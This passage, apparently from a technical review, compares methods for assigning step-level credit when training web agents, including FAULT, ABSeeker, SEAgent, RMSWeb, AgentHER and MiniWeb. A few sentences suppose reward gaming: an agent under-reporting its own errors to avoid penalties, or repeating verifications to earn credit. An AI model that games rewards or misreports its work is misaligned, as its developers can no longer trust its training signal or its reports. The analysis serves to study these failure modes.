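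Even the better judge made odd mistakes. Its labels matched the annotators' on only 17 of 30 steps in three WebShop episodes that the paper prints in full, and it labelled the decisive purchase a regression in both successful episodes. That label lowers the purchase's advantage by 0.1, whereas the correct label would have raised it by 0.2. The advantage probably stays positive because the episode succeeded, which is a good argument for keeping the correction small.

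### An agent that diagnoses its own failures

The agent can also judge its own steps. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first had GPT-5.6 Sol list the errors in 2,880 early ALFWorld episodes and sort them into types. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write such diagnoses of its own episodes, given their outcomes. Each reported error needs a type, a step number and an exact quotation from that step. A program rejects the report if the quotation does not appear in the step. This prevents invented evidence, although a genuine quotation does not prove that the step was a mistake.

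The outcomes then set a price for each type of error. A regression compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and estimates how strongly each type goes with failure. Types that do not go with failure cost nothing. If x<sub>k</sub> is the number of type-k errors per step and w<sub>k</sub> is the price of that type, the episode's total penalty is

$$P = \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\left(\sum_k w_k x_k,\;0,\;1\right)$$

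where the clip keeps the sum between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and twice goes back to a place it has forgotten searching, an error with a price of 1. It also makes one error with a price of 0.5. The sum is 0.125, so with λ at 40 the penalty is 5. FAULT splits it among the three guilty steps in proportion to their prices, which costs them 2, 2 and 1 and leaves the other 17 steps alone.

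A success in ALFWorld earns a reward of 10, and FAULT caps the penalty at 9, so no success can score below a failure. FAULT does not reinforce the diagnoses, because the agent could otherwise learn to avoid penalties by reporting fewer errors.

The penalties can change a lot. The first fit gave 12 of 20 error types a penalty of zero, including forgetting which places the agent had already searched, which soon had the largest penalty. The penalties measure association, not causation. Updating them during training may add little, since a version with fixed penalties solved 120 of 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and the full method solved 122.

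Zhu and colleagues tested whether penalties fell on the steps that caused failure, using 300 failed ALFWorld training episodes from FAULT and 300 from GiGPO. Another model, Qwen3.8-Max, read each episode without seeing the penalties and marked the earliest step whose correction would most likely have led to success. FAULT's heaviest penalty fell on the marked step in 82 of its 300 failures, compared with 21 of 300 for GiGPO. Random choice would match about 10, because each failure lasted 30 steps. GiGPO's heaviest penalty typically fell five steps after the marked step.

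This is good evidence that a diagnosis identifies different and more plausible causes of failure than comparing returns does. It does not establish that these are the true causes, because nobody replayed the episodes with the marked step corrected. The reference labels come from a language model, not from people. When the model labelled 48 episodes a second time, it chose a step within one step of its first choice in 75% of cases. FAULT also missed the marked step in 218 of 300 failures.

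Starting from Qwen3-4B, FAULT solved 91.0% of the ALFWorld tasks and GiGPO solved 80.6%, a difference of 14 tasks. On WebShop, FAULT led the same version of GiGPO by only 71.5% to 68.0%, and SEED, which trains on lessons written after each episode, reached 74.2%. Each of these results comes from a single run. FAULT also penalised steps in 62% of its successful episodes, which fits the evidence that successes contain many wasted steps, though some of the penalties may be mistaken.

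### Working backwards from a known answer

When a task asks for a fact, the developer already knows the answer and can use it to judge the search. *ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model the question and its answer and had it search the web for evidence connecting them. For a question whose answer is the skincare brand CeraVe, the model found six clues, including the ingredient ceramides, the brand's owner L'Oréal, and L'Oréal's founder, who graduated in 1904.

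A judge then scores each search step against these clues. A step starts at 1.0 and gains 0.8 for each correct clue it finds or verifies, or 0.4 for ruling out a wrong candidate. It loses 0.8 for dismissing a correct clue. A correct final answer adds 1.0, a wrong one subtracts 1.0, and the total stays between 0 and 2.

In one failed attempt at the CeraVe question, the agent connected ceramides with the brand at step 22, which scored 1.8. At step 35 it confirmed two clues about the owner and scored the maximum of 2.0. At step 56 it dropped CeraVe for a wrong candidate and scored 0.2, and its wrong answer at step 64 scored 0.

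Training standardises these scores within the group and credits each step with its own score plus the scores of later steps, each multiplied by 0.25 for every step of delay. A wrong answer ten steps after a good search therefore has its score multiplied by about one millionth, so it barely changes the credit the search receives.

Lu and colleagues scored 8,500 recorded episodes in this way. Nearly 10% of steps in failed episodes scored above 1.0, while about 4% of steps in successful episodes scored below 1.0. These shares are much smaller than those Cheng and colleagues found in ALFWorld, but the two studies used different standards. In ABSeeker, a search that finds nothing still counts as acceptable.

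A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the step scores correctly answered 37.3% of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. The same starting model scored 33.5% when trained with GRPO on outcomes alone. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, the figures were 39.1% and 36.3%.

The trained agent also searched for longer. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of better exploration, and the higher accuracy supports that interpretation. But the scoring rules don't penalize an agent for verifying the same clue again, so it could also earn credit by repeating itself.

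The method assumes that the clues describe the route a good search would take. An agent that finds CeraVe through other evidence gets only the base score for those steps. Many web tasks also have no answer to trace back. For a product return, a developer would have to replace the clues with conditions that the finished form must meet, such as the right order number and a valid reason.

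## How can good steps from failed episodes be recovered and used again?

A failed episode that starts with nine correct steps contains nine possible training examples, but a developer has to know where the episode went wrong to extract them. Published systems find that point using different rules, which can give different results for the same episode.

### The first error or the last

Suppose an agent has to add 12 cans of the cheapest Coca-Cola to the cart. It opens a sponsored lemonade by mistake, goes back, and later selects 6 cans instead of 12. In another attempt, it searches, sorts, opens the right product, selects 12 cans and succeeds.

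*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to find the first mistake from screenshots of the whole episode. It labels every earlier step correct and the mistake incorrect, and ignores the later steps. Wang and colleagues built a failure analyser alongside MiRA, their method of training with subgoals. The analyser compares the failed episode with successful ones and marks the first action that contradicts the successful strategy. RMSWeb, the Microsoft system by Liu and colleagues, searches backwards for a page where a successful and a failed attempt took different actions.

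| Step in the failed episode | SEAgent | MiRA's analyser | RMSWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Correct | | |
| 2. Open the lemonade | First error | First divergence | |
| 3. Go back | Ignored | | |
| 4. Sort by price | Ignored | | |
| 5. Open the right product | Ignored | | |
| 6. Select 6 cans | Ignored | | Last divergence |
| 7. Add to cart | Ignored | | |

Here the last divergence caused the failure, because the agent had already recovered from opening the lemonade. But if the agent had added the lemonade to the cart and left it there, that first error would have caused the failure even if the agent had later selected 12 cans.

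SEAgent's rule is meant to produce training labels from an agent's own attempts, and it works even if none of them succeeds. In the earlier product-return example, it could keep the nine correct fields. RMSWeb's rule picks out decisions worth practising, but it needs a successful attempt at the same task to supply the right action.

MiRA's analyser is a diagnostic tool and does not label training data. It looks for the earliest divergence because later errors often result from the first. In one task, the agent had to find where the series "The Chair" was filmed in Pennsylvania. At step 3 it opened the page for a 2007 film of the same name, and every later step followed from that mistake. If an agent gets stuck in a loop, the analyser marks the step that led into the loop. Wang and colleagues found that its failure categories matched human labels in 37 of 40 episodes, but they report no such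 check of the steps it marks.

### Training on the steps before the first error

Sun and colleagues tested their method on five desktop applications from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real software, so their results are only indirect evidence about websites. For each step labelled correct, the agent samples eight new actions from the same screen. An action earns 1 point for matching the recorded action's type and up to 1 more for similarity to it. GRPO then compares the eight scores. A separate term in the loss discourages the first wrong action.

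Training a separate agent for each of five applications raised the average success rate from 11.3% to 32.2%. DigiRL and WebRL, which use a critic to learn from judgments of whole episodes, both reached 21.8% with the same starting model and judge. A single agent that first learned from the five specialized agents' successful episodes and then continued training reached 34.5%.

Most of the benefit came from reinforcing correct steps. On the code editor VS Code, this alone raised the success rate from 13.0% to 34.8%, and also penalising the first error raised it to 37.7%. The reported rates fit 23 tasks attempted three times each, so the penalty added about two successes in 69 attempts. Increasing the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the success rate to 26.1%.

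The method depends heavily on its judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 860 episodes annotated by GPT-4o. When Sun and colleagues used a general 72-billion-parameter model instead, the VS Code agent reached only 11.6%, slightly worse than before training. Even with the trained judge, only 69.3% of the episodes it labeled successful on professional and office software had succeeded. If the judge finds no redundant steps in an episode it wrongly labeled successful, SEAgent labels every step correct, including the one that caused the failure. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the judge correctly identifies the first error.

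The rule also discards many useful steps. Even in a successful episode, SEAgent keeps only the steps before the first redundant one. If the successful cola attempt had included the lemonade detour, SEAgent would have kept only the search. The kept data therefore comes disproportionately from the beginnings of tasks, and includes the final purchase only from episodes without detours.

Failed episodes can also teach an agent to recover from mistakes. Gao and colleagues, who generate training episodes on simulated web pages, turn some failed routes into examples in which the agent recognises that an action has led away from the task and goes back.

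### Practising the decision that separated success from failure

Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on successful episodes by GPT-5.1. The models could then learn little more from most recorded steps, so RMSWeb looks for the decisions that separated a success from a failure at the same task. It mainly pairs successful attempts with failed ones from the data collection, but it also compares short successes with longer ones to find detours.

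Exact matching is unreliable on live pages, so for every pair of steps from the two attempts, RMSWeb compares the page addresses, the visible elements, the agent's notes and how far each attempt has progressed. It discards pairs whose situations are too different, along with those in which the attempts differ only in searching, or only in waiting, scrolling or going back. The rest receive a score:

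$$S = 0.5\,S_{\text{state}} + 0.25\,S_{\text{action}} + 0.25\,S_{\text{category}}$$

S<sub>state</sub> measures how similar the two situations are, and S<sub>action</sub> measures how meaningfully the next actions differ. For S<sub>category</sub>, a language model first assigns the failed attempt to one of eleven types of failure, such as finding the target but never completing the booking. The score is high if this failure appears in the nearby steps of one attempt but not the other.

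RMSWeb checks pairs from the end of the episodes backwards but keeps the one with the highest score, so the "last critical divergence" is not always the last. In the cola example, one attempt sorted the results and the other opened the lemonade. If that pair scored higher than the later pack-size decision, RMSWeb would keep it instead.

This process produced about 4,500 decisions. In one pair of attempts, the agent had to edit a job application on the site SEEK and reached the same sign-in panel both times. It clicked the sign-in button in the successful attempt and scrolled away in the other. In another pair, a security check blocked both attempts to research selling a car. The agent switched to a different search engine in one attempt and only wrote itself a plan in the other.

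RMSWeb trains the model only on steps from the successful attempt in each pair. From the cola pair, the model would practise selecting 12 cans on the page recorded in the successful attempt. RMSWeb uses failures to choose which steps from successes to practise, but it does not recover good steps from the failures themselves, such as the correct search and sort in the failed cola attempt. Its labels are fairly safe because even if RMSWeb picks the wrong cause of the failure, the model still practises an action from an attempt that worked.

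### What if every sampled action is wrong?

For each mined decision, the model samples eight actions, and a program compares each with the recorded action without opening a browser. An exact match scores 1.0, and an action with only a minor detail wrong scores 0.7. The right type of action with a wrong key detail, such as clicking "6 cans", scores 0.3, and anything else scores 0. Liu and colleagues avoid ordinary text similarity because it rates "100" and "1000" as nearly identical.

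Suppose seven of the eight actions scroll past the pack sizes and one selects 6 cans, which is the wrong size. The scores are seven zeros and one 0.3, so GRPO would give the wrong selection an advantage of about +2.5 because it is the best action in the group.

RMSWeb uses GRPO on a group of eight actions only if their scores differ enough and at least one action scores 0.55 or more. Otherwise, it trains the model directly on the recorded action, with a small weight. This supervised correction applies only to the action, so the model does not have to copy the teacher's reasoning. When all eight actions are right, the same correction changes little but helps the model retain what it has learned.

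During training, the share of groups that the 8-billion-parameter model failed because it lacked a good enough action fell from about 31% to 21%. The model initially gave the wrong action in a mined pair a higher probability than the right one, but by the end of training it slightly favored the right action.

The table shows success rates on three live-web benchmarks. WebTailBench has 609 complex tasks, some of which span several sites.

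| Model and training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, fine-tuned only | 82.65% | 59.44% | 55.39% |
| 8B, full RMSWeb | 86.39% | 66.44% | 57.74% |
| 8B, all recorded steps instead of mined decisions | 84.41% | 60.78% | 52.99% |
| 8B, no supervised correction | 84.69% | 60.56% | 56.71% |
| 8B, DAPO on the mined decisions | 84.92% | 62.67% | 54.74% |
| 32B, fine-tuned only | 86.45% | 66.11% | 51.62% |
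| 32B, full RMSWeb | 87.64% | 68.11% | 59.28% |

RMSWeb improved both models on all three benchmarks, by 2.4 to 7.0 points for the smaller model and 1.2 to 7.7 points for the larger one. On Online-Mind2Web, training on all recorded steps or leaving out the supervised correction eliminated most of the smaller model's gain.

The smaller differences are less certain. Each figure averages three evaluations, but Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The fine-tuned 32B model did worse on WebTailBench than the fine-tuned 8B model, which suggests that scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the method. The ablations show that a small, selected set works better than the full data, but not that the last divergence is the best choice, because they don't compare the chosen decisions with first divergences or with 4,500 steps chosen at random. They also don't test simple fine-tuning on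 the mined decisions, which might achieve some of the same gain.

An action that works but differs from the recorded one earns little or no reward, as with other comparisons against recorded routes. Liu and colleagues suggest training in a real browser with outcome rewards as the next step.

### Giving a failed episode a different task

A failed attempt at one task can be a successful attempt at another. The failed cola episode, for example, demonstrates how to add 6 cans of the cheapest Coca-Cola to the cart. Changing the task to match what the agent did is called hindsight relabelling. It comes from Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 method that replaces the goal an agent missed with the one it reached.

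Relabelling turns the choice of 6 cans into a correct step, but it doesn't remove the lemonade detour. An agent that learned from the whole episode would still learn to open the lemonade and go back.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. A first check discards episodes that have serious flaws, such as invented observations, or too little useful content. A model then lists what the agent achieved, and GPT-4o-mini writes a new instruction to match. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, independently checks whether the episode fully satisfies the new instruction.

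If no instruction passes both models' checks, the published procedure can fall back on one whose confidence score from GPT-4o-mini was slightly too low. That instruction enters the training data without the second model checking it.

Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts at WebArena tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo, an old agent chosen because it was weak. AgentHER found new tasks for 2,144 of the failures, for a total of $2.98. The next table gives the success rates of Qwen2.5-7B on 200 WebArena tasks that were not used to collect the data.

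| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original tasks | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Failures relabelled with random tasks | 20.4% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% |

Across four models, AgentHER beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 8.7 points. Some of this gain may come from training on more web actions, since pairing failed episodes with random new tasks also gave a better result than successes alone. Pairing them with tasks that fit the actions added another 6.1 points.

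AgentHER also uses DPO, which makes the episode more likely under the new task and less likely under the old one. This partly restores the original credit problem, because under the old task DPO lowers the probability of correct steps, such as searching for Coca-Cola and sorting by price, along with that of choosing the wrong pack size. DPO still improved the overall success rate, which was 24.0% without it.

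The main risk is that the new task is false. Human annotators judged 97.1% of a sample of accepted WebArena examples valid, but one accepted example that the paper uses to illustrate the method is invalid. The agent had to list a user's open GitLab issues that had not been updated in 30 days. It found 11 open issues, 8 of them recently updated, and answered "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found." By those numbers, it should have listed the other three.

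AgentHER's new task was to list all the user's open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted it because the agent had seen all 11 issues on the page. But the agent had answered with a count of 8 and listed none of them. An agent trained on this example would learn to answer a request for a list with an incorrect count.

The new task can also be too easy. In an example with online tools instead of websites, an agent failed to find a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that was open after 9 pm on Sundays and had vegan menus. The new task was only to find the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, which the episode satisfies because the difficult conditions are gone. AgentHER asks for a task of similar complexity, but its second model checks only whether the episode satisfies the instruction. If new tasks often omit the difficult conditions, the training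 data will contain few of the conditions that agents most need to practise.

Relabelling also helped less when Ding repeated it with failures from the improved agent. The success rate rose from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%, while the share of failures that AgentHER could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66.0%.

### From single steps to skills

Practising a skill separately requires a clear start and end and a way to check the result, which ordinary recordings lack. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, avoid this problem by defining the skills first. Their collection of 65 simulated websites, MiniWeb, is based on 37 interactions, such as setting a filter with a slider or editing a spreadsheet cell. Human annotators combined these into 369 tasks and marked where each interaction began and ended in their demonstrations.

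MiniWeb checks each interaction in a task separately. In one task, an agent had to search a map for coffee, set the minimum rating to 4.0 stars and open a particular café. It opened the right café but left the rating filter unchanged. An outcome score would be 0, whereas MiniWeb's checks show that the filter step failed. Across ten open models, the weakest skill was dragging and gestures, with a 12.4% success rate. In 72% of the failures, the agent had reached the right slider or drawing area and then failed at the gesture itself or just after it.

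Small weaknesses compound in longer tasks. The ten agents completed 62% of tasks with a single interaction, and their success rate on longer tasks was close to 0.62<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of interactions. At that rate, they would complete about 24% of tasks with three interactions.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues then generated 3,128 short training episodes, nearly all of them covering just one interaction each. A language model wrote a script to carry out each episode, and a program kept the episode only if the required change was absent at the start and present at the end. Although these episodes were not recovered from failures, training on them tests whether practising isolated steps helps with whole tasks, which also matters for recovered steps.

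On 13 unseen MiniWeb sites, practice raised Qwen3.5-4B's success at single interactions from 55.3% to 80.3%. Its success on whole tasks barely changed, and it fell on all three outside benchmarks. The result changed when a planner, the same model without the extra training, gave the trained agent one short instruction at a time.

| Agent | Unseen MiniWeb sites | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web | WebVoyager |
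|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.7% | 27.1% | 17.9% | 45.5% |
| Trained on skills | 39.2% | 20.3% | 8.6% | 32.8% |
| Planner with untrained agent | 45.2% | 30.7% | 21.8% | 59.9% |
| Planner with agent trained on whole tasks | 47.8% | 34.2% | 23.2% | 62.1% |
| Planner with agent trained on skills | 58.1% | 36.4% | 33.9% | 65.5% |

Without a planner, the trained agent often stopped after the first part of a task, as it had during practice. On WebArena-Lite, its median episode fell from 40 actions to 8. Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested whether early stopping was the only problem by removing the final "done" step from the training episodes. After this change, 96% of the agent's episodes reached the 40-action limit, but it solved only 34.4% of tasks on the unseen MiniWeb sites and 22.5% on WebArena-Lite. Neither result differed significantly from that of the version that stopped early.

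Some of the lost success came from poor final answers, since the agent no longer practised finishing. The agent had also learned the individual interactions without learning how to choose the next one. Even on tasks that needed no answer, it solved only 39.8%, compared with 61.0% for the planner with the skill-trained agent.

The skill-trained agent with the planner beat the untrained agent by 9.3 points on WebArena-Lite, 16.1 on Online-Mind2Web and 20.0 on WebVoyager. Planning alone accounts for 14.4 of the 20.0 points on WebVoyager, while skill practice accounts for most of the gain on Online-Mind2Web. Skill practice also clearly beat whole-task practice on Online-Mind2Web, but its advantage on WebArena-Lite and WebVoyager could be due to chance.

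Two of MiniWeb's training sites reuse data from WebArena's forum and code-hosting sites. Leaving out the WebArena-Lite tasks on those two sites reduces the full system's gain only from 9.3 points to 8.9. The planner also adds model calls. On WebArena-Lite, the full system made about 58 calls per episode, compared with 29 for the untrained agent, although both had the same limit on website actions.
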